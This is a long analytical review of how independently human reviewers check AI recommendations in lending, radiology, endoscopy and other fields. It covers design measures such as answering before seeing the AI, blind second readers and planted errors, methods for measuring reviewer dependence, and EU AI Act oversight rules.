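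Part of the explanation could be that higher rates make loans harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from the staff's ability to recognise risk, and concluded that the staff's ability mattered more. They believe the staff had the same information as the algorithm but processed it differently. If so, reviewers can add something even without private information, although the loan specialists and the German bankers did not.

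But the platform did not choose every borrower it verified at random. If staff checked some because something looked wrong, or found documents that are not part of the recorded profile, matching borrowers on their profiles would not remove the difference. The staff's advantage would then be private information after all. Woo and colleagues study interest rates, so they don't have to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, but the default results presumably exclude borrowers who failed verification and never received a loan.

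Officers with private information can still do harm if they also overrule the model when they know nothing new. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment with loan officers, Tian Lu and colleagues found that overrides have to be selective. The researchers varied whether officers could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation, although the introduction to *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview with Lu, describes the officers as having been encouraged to question the AI. Seeing the factors did not make officers disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. They corrected errors mainly where the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Excessive disagreement made decisions worse.

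According to Lu, wrong rejections fell without a significant rise in approvals that ended in default. In the interview, Lu gives no effect sizes and doesn't explain how the researchers knew which rejected applicants would have repaid. The claim about wrong rejections depends on that knowledge.

*1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports a related field experiment with an Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation of the model's output. This may be because evaluators can only check an explanation if they have enough information to compare it with. It could also help explain why these results differ from those of the experiments in medicine, where explanations often did not stop clinicians from following wrong advice.

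### How incentives affect overrides

Private information can't explain all of the officers' overrides at the Chinese lender. Chen and colleagues found that officers did worse relative to the model when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who brought in the application. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. These effects were at least as large as most of the effects of private information.

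In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated officers. After that, private information was associated with larger gains, and most of the incentive problems became smaller, though pressure from colleagues' results did not. The change happened at a single company, so something else may have contributed. Fatigue and complicated applications did more harm under the new policy, perhaps because officers had more to think about. These cognitive limits explained more of the variation in officers' results than private information and incentives combined.

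Incentives can also determine which way reviewers override a model. The Chinese company brought in officers because its model was rejecting too many applicants, and the officers approved many of those applicants. In Jansen and colleagues' car-loan study, underwriters had an incentive to offer low rates to win business. At LendingClub, staff raised rates, and Woo and colleagues think some of the increase was a precaution. A reviewer who regrets a default more than overcharging a borrower will add a safety margin even without evidence that the algorithm is wrong.

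Frequent overrides are weak evidence of independent judgement. An officer under pressure to approve loans may correct many of a model's wrong rejections while letting nearly all of its bad approvals stand. This review would be nearly useless to a bank that relies on the officer to prevent losses. The experiment with loan specialists paid them in a way that favoured neither approving nor rejecting, which makes the results easier to interpret but the setting less like that of most lenders.

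### Which cases reach a reviewer

Lenders often don't ask a person to review every case. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts about consumer lending in Germany, where banks typically use a traffic-light system. A green light means staff should generally approve the loan, and a red light means they should reject it. A yellow light means the system has no clear recommendation, and a risk analyst decides largely independently of it. The interviewees said these systems use fixed rules, not machine learning.

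The interviewees valued human judgement mainly for unusual cases. One described an applicant who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing a pension ten months later. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system would have treated the applicant as having no income. Experience can also mislead people, as when a credit department turned down a business because an earlier customer from the same industry had defaulted.

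Züger and colleagues sorted the influences on reviewers into political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal factors (a PESTEL analysis). This organises what people say in interviews but can't measure how much each factor matters. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from HIIG, the Berlin research institute behind the project, notes that some employees did not know whether their bank's system used AI or fixed rules. It warns that this uncertainty could lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

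The traffic-light system makes the analyst more independent, because a yellow light gives no clear recommendation to follow. But it limits which errors the analyst can catch. Suppose the system would get 500 of 10,000 applications wrong, and 300 of those errors are among the 2,000 applications that get a yellow light. An analyst who misses 20% of the 300 lets 60 errors through. The other 200 get a green or red light, and all of them pass if staff follow the system there. So 260 of the 500 errors, or 52%, get through, even though the analyst catches 80% of the errors in the cases they review.

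The choice of cases also affects what researchers find. In a random sample of ordinary applications, such as the one the loan specialists judged, a person may have little to add. Interviewees, by contrast, remember the cases in which the system failed and a person noticed. Both accounts can be accurate for the same bank, but neither shows how many errors pass in the cases that nobody looks at closely.

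None of these studies covers fraud alerts, insurance claims or trading, and their results may not apply there. A fraud analyst who sees only the transactions that a system has flagged can't correct the ones it missed, however independent their judgement is. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim may never find out, much like a lender that rejects a good applicant. Rejected trades are easier to study, because the market price usually shows what they would have earned.

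Even the lending studies mainly report overall accuracy, interest rates or profit. A safeguard depends on how often reviewers err when the AI is wrong, and the savings-bank experiment's design comes closest to measuring this. Each banker judged the same loans before and after seeing the model's rating, and the researchers knew how the loans turned out. They could therefore count how often a wrong rating led bankers to give up their own correct recommendation, although 27 bankers and 24 loans would be too few for a precise estimate.

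## What makes a review more independent, and what does that cost?

An organisation can make a reviewer's errors overlap less with the AI system's by changing what the reviewer sees and when, which reduces the system's influence on the reviewer. It can also reduce the overlap that arises because the same cases are difficult for both, but for that it has to give the reviewer something the system didn't have. Researchers have mostly tested ways to reduce influence, and these often make reviewers less likely to accept correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones.

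### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI output

One common measure is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation and then let them change it. This keeps the recommendation from influencing their first answer, but it can still influence the final decision. Answering first also doesn't make a case any easier, so a misleading scan can still lead the reviewer and the AI to the same mistake.

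In the version of the running example where 10% of cases are hard for both sides, the reviewer's first answers are wrong in 194 of the 500 cases that the AI system gets wrong. A reviewer who kept every answer after seeing the recommendations would let those 194 errors through. A reviewer who gave up 35% of the 306 right answers would let through another 107, for a total of 301. The endoscopists and the physicians answering dermatology questions gave up right answers at about this rate when the advice was wrong, although they had all answered before seeing it.

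Three experiments compared people who saw the AI output at once with people who had to think first:

- Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, while others had to request it or wait 30 seconds for it. Psychologists call such steps *cognitive forcing*. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.
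- Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the output of a real AI tool with the image, and eight recorded a diagnosis first.
- Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised 240 trainee teachers to answer first, see the recommendation first or work without AI. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the recommendations contained a planted error.

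| Correct decisions | AI wrong, output shown at once | AI wrong, own thinking first | AI right, output shown at once | AI right, own thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 8% | 27% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 62% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| Yan | 37% | 54% | 66% | 65% |

Buçinca and colleagues don't give separate results for correct suggestions, but the values in the table follow from their overall figures. The values for Fogliato and colleagues cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.

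In all three experiments, people who had to think first did better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. Whether overall accuracy improves therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If $p$ is the AI system's error rate, $g$ the gain in accuracy when it is wrong and $l$ the loss when it is right, the measure pays off only if:

$$p \, g > (1 - p) \, l$$

By this test, the AI system would have to be wrong in more than 21% of cases in the meal experiment, 33% in the X-ray experiment and 6% in the teaching experiment. The AI system in the running example is wrong in only 5%. At that rate, thinking first would add about five wrongful overrides for each additional AI error caught, based on the meal experiment, ten based on the X-ray experiment and one based on the teaching experiment. A hospital might accept even ten unnecessary scans to find one more tumour, but a bank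 might not accept that ratio for loans.

These ratios are very uncertain because they change a lot with small differences in the cases where the AI is right. Chance could easily have produced either difference in the X-ray experiment. In the teaching experiment, the confidence interval for the effect with correct advice runs from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 3. The evidence for a benefit with wrong advice is much stronger in that experiment, where trainees who answered first did about as well with misleading recommendations as trainees without AI. But they still gave up at least 16% of their correct first answers after a misleading recommendation.

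Participants in the meal experiment who worked without AI were right on 49% of the questions that the simulated AI got wrong. Forcing steps therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong suggestions immediately. Participants found the system more complex with these steps. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design is safer.

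Forcing steps don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

### Why people keep or change a first answer

Once people have committed to an answer, they may also ignore good advice. The radiologists who diagnosed first in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI tool's output. They changed about 5% of the decisions where they disagreed with it. Judging by the published accuracy figures, the tool was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. These radiologists also found the tool less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

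In German breast screening, by contrast, radiologists changed their assessment after about half of the safety-net alerts. They saw these alerts only occasionally, whereas the veterinary radiologists had 33 results to compare for every image. A rare alert may be easier to take seriously than a long list, but radiologists may also be more willing to reconsider when they could be missing a cancer.

The timing of advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions significantly improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis but helped very little afterwards. If that holds generally, having reviewers answer before they see the advice protects them from wrong advice partly by making all advice less effective.

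*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that scored 70 physicians' reasoning on difficult cases. Those who consulted a version of GPT-4 from the start scored 85%, and those who consulted it after answering scored only slightly lower, at 82%, a non-significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who used the AI from the start scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. The trial planted no errors in the AI's advice, so it shows how much answering first lowers scores when advice is mostly good, but not how much it protects against wrong advice.

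Answering first added 57 seconds per case to about ten and a half minutes, which was also not a significant difference. After the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. All six came from the same group, so the 92-second figure comes from a less fair comparison. The veterinary radiologists took about as long in either order.

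The order can also make the AI system less independent of the person. Physicians who answered before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 cases, its suggestions included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. The figure was 3% when it had not seen a physician's answers. An organisation that wants two separate judgements therefore has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI system as well.

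Even a reviewer's first answer may be influenced by the AI system if the reviewer has used it before. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI system later made the same type of error without it. A radiologist who has seen thousands of recommendations may have learned to overlook what the software overlooks, and hiding the current recommendation would not undo that.

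### Adding a blind second reader and an arbiter

A stricter measure is never to show the reviewer the AI output. The reviewer and the AI system each judge every case, and a third person settles the disagreements. This prevents the current recommendation from influencing the reviewer, but the reviewer and the system may still get the same hard cases wrong, and the recommendation may influence the third person, who usually sees both answers.

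In the running example with hard cases, the two sides disagree in 1,112 cases. If the arbiter settles a share $s$ of these correctly, the total number of errors is:

$$194 + 1{,}112 \, (1 - s)$$

An arbiter who settles 90% of disagreements correctly leaves about 305 errors, and one who settles 95% correctly leaves about 250. The arbiter has to be right in more than 72% of disagreements to do as well as the AI system alone, which makes 500 errors. That may be difficult, because 44% of the disagreements come from the 10% of cases that are hard for both the reviewer and the AI system. In British breast screening, human arbiters overruled many of the AI tool's correct warnings.

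Hiding which answer came from the AI system might make arbitration fairer, but the benefit could be small. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated the same advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label did not affect how much they relied on the advice or how accurate they were.

The arbiter never sees the 194 cases in which the reviewer and the AI system agree on a wrong answer. An organisation could also send the arbiter some of the cases on which they agree, but only 2.2% of those are wrong, so it would have to pay for about 46 extra readings per joint error. It also pays for a full unaided reading of all 10,000 cases, and the reviewer gets no help from correct recommendations during that reading.

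Software that keeps the recommendation hidden is more reliable than a rule telling reviewers not to look, since nurses' mandatory double-checks were rarely independent.

### Giving the reviewer information the model lacks

Hiding the recommendation doesn't help a loan officer who reads the same incomplete file as the credit model. The officer needs another source of information, such as a conversation with the applicant. Ghanem (2026) makes a similar argument in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* about AI models that write and test software. If the written specification is wrong, a test that only compares the program with the specification will not find the mistake. The tester has to check the program against what it is supposed to achieve.

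In the earlier example of loan files with a missing record, an officer who hasn't seen the model's output misses 185 of the model's 500 errors, 176 of them on the 1,000 incomplete files. If calling the applicant recovered the missing record for half of the incomplete files, and the officer was then wrong on 5% of those files instead of 55%, the officer would miss 105 of the model's errors.

The officer would also make 170 fewer mistakes on incomplete files where the model is right. Forcing steps tend to reduce one kind of error while increasing another, but new information can reduce both.

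The main drawback of a more independent review is the time it takes. If each call takes half an hour, as at the Chinese small-business lender, calling the 1,000 applicants with incomplete files takes 500 hours, or two hours for each error avoided. But the lender may not be able to tell which files are incomplete. If it has to call all 10,000 applicants, avoiding each error takes 20 hours.

The best evidence for this measure is indirect. Information the AI system lacked seems to have helped both radiologists and the Chinese lender's officers, but neither result shows how many of the system's errors it helped them catch. Personal connections to applicants can also introduce new errors, as they did at the lender.

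### Showing confidence scores or explanations

A confidence score can reduce harmful influence if it is low when the AI system is likely to be wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which seeing a model's confidence helped people judge how far to trust it. But in the meal experiment, people who saw both an explanation and a warning that the AI was uncertain did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Confidence scores also can't help with errors the AI system makes confidently, and may make those errors more persuasive.

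The way software presents a confidence score can influence reviewers as much as the score does. The veterinary radiologists saw an exact score for each finding, plus a red triangle if the score was 60% or higher. Those who saw the output immediately reported 48% of findings with scores of 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those with scores of 55% to 59%. The scores in these two ranges are close, so the triangle probably caused most of the difference.

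Some of it must have another cause, because the radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds after seeing the triangle, yet they also reported more of the findings just above the threshold (40% against 25%). Those findings may simply have been easier to see. The difference between the two groups still suggests that a simple flag pulls people towards the AI's answer more than a number does. This effect helped the loan specialists who saw only whether a score was above 50, because they had been giving good advice too little weight, but it would do harm where reviewers already defer too much.

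Explanations can reduce the AI's influence on reviewers if they help reviewers check the recommendation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, a loan officer can quickly check an explanation that points to a bounced payment on a particular bank statement, but an explanation that lists "income stability" as a factor gives the officer little to check.

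Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, as some of the experiments in medicine found. In the meal experiment, participants who saw wrong suggestions with explanations were right only 8% of the time. But nobody saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. Requiring people to work through the explanation may help. *First Impressions* cites research by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved decisions about diabetes.

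### Training, warnings and lighter workloads

Training and warnings are inexpensive, but there is little evidence that they make reviewers more independent. Physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still did worse with flawed suggestions. Everett and colleagues reminded participants that the AI could be wrong, yet when physicians answered first and then consulted it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI support may bring larger benefits when physicians also receive training in AI. But those benefits could come from accepting more correct advice, without any improvement in catching errors.

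A general warning can also do harm if it makes reviewers distrust right and wrong recommendations equally. In the running example with independent errors, a reviewer who keeps their own judgement in an additional 10% of all disagreements catches 45 more AI errors but also overrides 95 more correct recommendations. Training therefore has to help reviewers recognise which recommendations are wrong.

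Letting reviewers see the system fail may make them more independent than telling them that it can fail. The experiment with a simulated life-support system gives borderline evidence for this, but the students also trusted the aid less for some time after an early failure.

Limiting workload gives reviewers time to form their own judgement. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure brought pathologists' estimates closer to the AI's, although it did not lead the pathologists to reverse more correct judgements. Their estimates moved towards good AI estimates as well as bad ones, so giving reviewers more time could also reduce the benefit of good advice.

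An organisation that can't hire more reviewers can give each case more time only by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose a quick review of all 10,000 cases misses 275 of the 500 AI errors, and the same staff could carefully review 3,000 cases and miss only 20% of the errors in them. The careful review lets fewer errors through only if those 3,000 cases contain more than 56% of the errors. A random selection would contain about 30%, so about 380 errors would get through. Lighter workloads therefore help only if the organisation adds staff or has a good way to pick the cases most likely to be wrong.

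### How reviewers change with long use

Reviewers who rely on an AI system for months or years may lose the skills they need to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced AI detection. According to early figures in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.1% afterwards.

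If 40% of the patients in both periods had an adenoma, endoscopists working without AI would have missed about 29% of those patients before AI was introduced and 45% afterwards. An organisation that had measured this error rate only before introducing AI wouldn't notice the increase.

But the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients examined without AI in the later period might have been less likely to have adenomas, or the endoscopists' working conditions might have changed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution about the result. A loss of skill is still plausible. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used AI detection.

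Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. This doesn't clearly contradict the Polish result. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval includes a drop of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The inexperienced endoscopists were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last period.

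The studies also measured different situations. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter for reviewers who use AI every day.

AI might help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences between the individuals could explain the result.

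Loss of vigilance is a separate problem. A reviewer who has stopped checking recommendations closely may still do well when working alone, so tests without AI would not reveal the change. Planting errors in the AI's recommendations is one way to test for it.

An organisation could preserve its reviewers' skill by having them work regularly without AI. This would also keep its estimate of their unaided error rate up to date, but the reviewers would lose the AI system's help in those sessions. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists' results suggest that for every 100 colonoscopies they perform without AI, they would miss polyps of 5 mm or more in about three to eight patients in whom they would have found one with it.

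## How can a reviewer's independence be measured and shown to a regulator?

Regular sessions without AI also give an organisation part of the data it needs to measure its reviewers' independence. The degree of dependence combines shared difficulty and influence in one number, so it can't show whether it would help more to hide the recommendation or to give the reviewer more information. To separate the two, the organisation needs three error rates:

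- $k$ is the reviewer's unaided error rate on all cases.
- $w$ is the reviewer's unaided error rate on the cases that the AI system gets wrong.
- $c$ is the reviewer's error rate on those same cases with the recommendation shown, which is the conditional error rate.

### Separating shared difficulty from influence

The only difference between $k$ and $w$ is which cases they cover, so a gap between them reflects shared difficulty. The only difference between $w$ and $c$ is what the reviewer sees, so a gap between those two reflects influence. Each gap can go on the same scale as the degree of dependence:

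$$\text{total} = \frac{c - k}{1 - k} \qquad \text{shared} = \frac{w - k}{1 - k} \qquad \text{influence} = \frac{c - w}{1 - w}$$

Subtracting each of these from 1 leaves a ratio of success rates:

$$1 - \text{total} = \frac{1 - c}{1 - k} \qquad 1 - \text{shared} = \frac{1 - w}{1 - k} \qquad 1 - \text{influence} = \frac{1 - c}{1 - w}$$

Multiplying the last two ratios cancels $1 - w$ and gives the first:

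$$1 - \text{total} = (1 - \text{shared}) \times (1 - \text{influence})$$

In the running example with hard cases, $k$ is 0.10 and $w$ is 0.388. If the reviewer misses 60% of the AI system's errors after seeing its recommendations, $c$ is 0.60. Total dependence is then 0.50 / 0.90 = 56%, a little above THERP's high level. Shared difficulty is 0.288 / 0.90 = 32%, and influence is 0.212 / 0.612 = 35%.

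Of the 300 AI errors that pass review, 50 would be expected if the errors were independent, shared difficulty accounts for another 144, and influence accounts for the remaining 106. The two percentages don't sum to 56% because influence can only affect the 306 errors the reviewer would have caught alone.

The split helps an organisation choose a remedy. Removing all influence would prevent 106 errors. Removing all shared difficulty would prevent about 94 errors if influence stayed at 35%, because the recommendations would still mislead the reviewer in some of the cases that had become easier.

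Two of the medical experiments recorded enough to calculate all three rates:

| | $k$ | $w$ | $c$ | Total | Shared difficulty | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10% | 39% | 60% | 56% | 32% | 35% |
| Endoscopists, colorectal lesions | 23% | 48% | 58% | 46% | 32% | 20% |
| Physicians, dermatology questions | 29% | 48% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 35% |

The two groups of clinicians were equally likely to misdiagnose the cases the AI got wrong when they worked without its advice, but the dermatology answers misled physicians more than the AI tool misled endoscopists. The influence figures are net effects. Endoscopists gave up 36% of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice, but they also corrected some of their own mistakes in those cases, so their net figure was 20%.

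Yang and Park set any negative estimate of dependence to zero. An organisation studying reviewers should keep negative estimates, because they can mean that a strange recommendation made reviewers look more carefully. Replacing them with zero also makes the average dependence across several groups look higher than it is.

Except for $k$, these rates cover only the cases the AI system gets wrong. An organisation also has to count wrongful overrides, or it could mistake a reviewer who rejects everything for an excellent safeguard.

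### How many cases does the measurement take?

The precision of $c$ depends on how many AI errors the reviewers face, and the total number of cases matters only because it determines how many errors there are. For a 95% confidence interval of 10 percentage points either side, the number of AI errors needed is approximately:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times c \, (1 - c)}{0.10^2}$$

With $c$ = 0.60, this is about 92 errors. An AI system that is wrong in 5% of cases makes that many errors in about 1,850 cases, and the organisation has to know the right answer in every case to find them. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, it takes about 9,200 cases, so it is harder to show that reviewers catch the mistakes of a more accurate system.

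Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side requires four times as many errors. If a new screen layout lowers $c$ from 60% to 50%, a test needs about 385 AI errors with each layout to have the standard 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Collecting that many errors means following up about 7,700 cases per layout, more than many hospital departments or small lenders could manage.

Influence is harder to estimate than $c$ because it combines two uncertain rates. If two groups of reviewers each judge 92 cases that the AI got wrong, and only one group sees the AI's recommendations, the interval around an influence of 35% runs from about 12% to 52%. If the same reviewers answer before and after seeing the recommendation, and nobody changes a wrong answer to a right one, the interval narrows to about 22% to 47%. But answering first can itself reduce influence, so the narrower interval may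 not apply to reviewers who normally see the recommendation immediately.

All these figures assume that each error provides separate evidence. The dermatology study has exactly 92 decisions with wrong advice, but they come from 46 physicians who saw two wrong answers each. If all the physicians had the same questions, the result would be strong evidence about those two questions but much weaker evidence about wrong answers in general. An organisation should spread its sample over many cases and many reviewers.

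Ghanem, writing about AI models that build and test software, recommends reporting figures for each class of fault separately and measuring again whenever the model changes. This is good advice, but a hospital that needs 92 errors in each of four classes would have to collect about 7,400 cases at a 5% error rate. The developer may release the next version before the hospital has finished.

### Three ways to collect the data

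An organisation can withhold the recommendation in a random share of live cases while the AI system runs in the background. The cases where the recommendation is withheld give $k$ and $w$, and the others give $c$. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be equally difficult. The German screening study lacked random assignment, since radiologists chose which software to use for each mammogram.

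Withholding recommendations gives the most realistic data, but it takes about 3,700 cases to obtain 92 AI errors in each group, and reviewers lose the system's help in half of those cases. An organisation can limit the harm by revealing the recommendation after the reviewer has recorded an answer. The organisation uses that first answer for $k$ and $w$, and the patient still benefits because the reviewer can reconsider the case after seeing the recommendation.

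Blind re-reading is a cheaper method, in which the organisation takes old cases with known outcomes, removes the AI output and the original decision, and has reviewers judge them again. It can select 92 cases that the AI system got wrong and mix them with 92 that it got right.

The reviewer in the running example would be wrong in about 24% of this mixed set, because AI errors make up half of its cases instead of 5%. Using 24% as $k$ would lower the estimate of shared difficulty from 32% to about 20%. The organisation therefore has to weight the two halves by how common they are in practice, which brings $k$ back to 10%. Reviewers may also remember some of the cases, or take less care because no patient or borrower depends on the answer. Blind re-reading doesn't give a new estimate of $c$, which has to come from the original decisions.

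The third option is to plant errors by giving reviewers wrong recommendations on cases with known answers. Ninety-two planted errors are enough to estimate how often reviewers miss them, without waiting for 1,850 outcomes. Spread over 10,000 cases, they would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 5% to about 6%, so reviewers would have little reason to be suspicious. The software has to reveal each planted error before anyone acts on the decision.

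But planting errors in cases that the AI system would have got right makes reviewers look better than they are, because those cases are easier than average. With the same influence of 35%, the reviewer in the running example would miss about 40% of these planted errors, compared with 60% of the system's own. Reusing the system's real mistakes from earlier cases avoids most of this problem.

Ghanem proposes using the gap to measure independence. The *coincident-failure ratio* is the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors planted independently of the system. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. Here the ratio would be 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.

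If reviewers see a recommendation in both sets, the ratio mostly reflects shared difficulty, because influence raises both miss rates. A reviewer who accepts everything misses every error in both sets and gets a perfect ratio of 1, so an organisation would have to report the miss rates alongside the ratio. Ghanem separately recommends tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch, with and without AI. Ghanem proposes these measures without testing them, and warns that people can learn to recognise a fixed set of test cases, so organisations should keep the set confidential and change it regularly.

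Planting errors regularly may also keep reviewers alert. This is useful, but it changes what the organisation is measuring, because reviewers who expect tests may check more carefully than colleagues in a department that doesn't run them.

All three methods need correct answers that don't come from the reviewers or the AI system. A lender could get them by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise reject and accepting the extra defaults.

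### Why agreement and override rates prove little

Most organisations already record how often reviewers agree with the AI system and how often they override it. These figures are cheap because they don't require anyone to know the right answer, but for the same reason they can't show whether the reviewers catch errors. Each of these three reviewers overrides 500 of 10,000 recommendations:

| AI errors corrected | Wrongful overrides | Total errors | Conditional error rate |
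|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 300 | 600 | 60% |
| 25 | 475 | 950 | 95% |

All three reviewers agree with the AI system 95% of the time. The reviewer in the top row is perfect, and the one in the bottom row overrides recommendations at random.

A low override rate can at least reveal poor review if the organisation knows how often the AI system is wrong. Each override can correct at most one error, so a reviewer who overrides 1% of recommendations when the system is wrong in 5% lets through at least 80% of its errors. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. That holds for a long record, but at a 5% error rate, a reviewer who has seen only 20 cases has a 36% chance of having seen no errors.

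Agreement becomes more informative in combination with accuracy. When a case has only two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI system disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If $g$ is their agreement rate, $p$ the AI system's error rate and $e$ the error rate of the reviewer's final decisions, the joint error rate is:

$$P(A \text{ and } R) = \frac{g + p + e - 1}{2}$$

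For the reviewer in the middle row, this gives (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.06 − 1) / 2 = 3%, or 300 cases. An organisation can therefore calculate $c$ from three overall figures, even if it never matched the reviewer's errors to the system's. However, the result is sensitive to small errors in those figures. If $e$ is really 7% instead of 6%, the number of joint errors rises from 300 to 350.

### Converting the mammography results

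Published studies often report only some of the rates needed. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives $c$ but not $k$ or $w$, because nobody read the images unaided.

It is still possible to set rough bounds. Suppose that correct suggestions never made the radiologists less accurate on average, that wrong ones never made them more accurate, and that the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. The radiologists' unaided accuracy then lies somewhere between their accuracy with wrong suggestions and their accuracy with correct ones. Since $1 - \text{total}$ equals $(1 - c)/(1 - k)$, dependence is highest if they would have been as accurate alone as with correct suggestions:

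| Radiologists' experience | $c$ | Total dependence if 60% right alone | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80.2% | 67% | 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 75.2% | 59% | 69% |
| Very experienced | 54.5% | 24% | 45% |

The lowest possible value is zero in every group. A value of zero would require the inexperienced radiologists to be right in only 20% of cases on their own, which is hard to believe but consistent with the published accuracy figures.

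The bounds do support one conclusion, that the inexperienced radiologists were probably more dependent than the very experienced ones, and not merely less accurate. Dependence among the very experienced can't exceed 45%. Among the inexperienced, it is above 45% unless they would have got fewer than about 36% of the images right alone. But there were only five very experienced radiologists, so chance could account for much of the difference.

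These percentages may also overstate how many wrong suggestions the radiologists adopted. The scale they used has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the wrong suggestion and choose a different wrong category, which still counts as an error in $c$. An organisation whose reviewers choose among several options should count these cases separately.

Comparing reviewers with a group that works without AI removes most of the guesswork. In the experiment with pictures of meals, $w$ was 51%. Influence was about 84% for people who saw the suggestion immediately (92% wrong) and 45% for those who had to think first (73% wrong).

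### What European and British law requires

An organisation that has measured the three rates could show them to a regulator, along with the number of AI errors they are based on, the version of the system, and how it established the right answers. The main rules on human review in the EU, the UK and the US do not require this. They mostly concern whether reviewers have the information, authority and competence to disagree.

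Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing reviewer independence. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output.

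Awareness is a weak requirement, because even physicians trained in AI did worse when given flawed suggestions. A provider could therefore make reviewers fully aware of automation bias without lowering $c$. The article doesn't require anyone to measure $c$ or to show that reviewers catch a minimum share of errors.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. "Separately" suggests that the reviewers shouldn't influence each other. But they start from the same match, and both can make the same mistake if two people look alike in a poor photograph.

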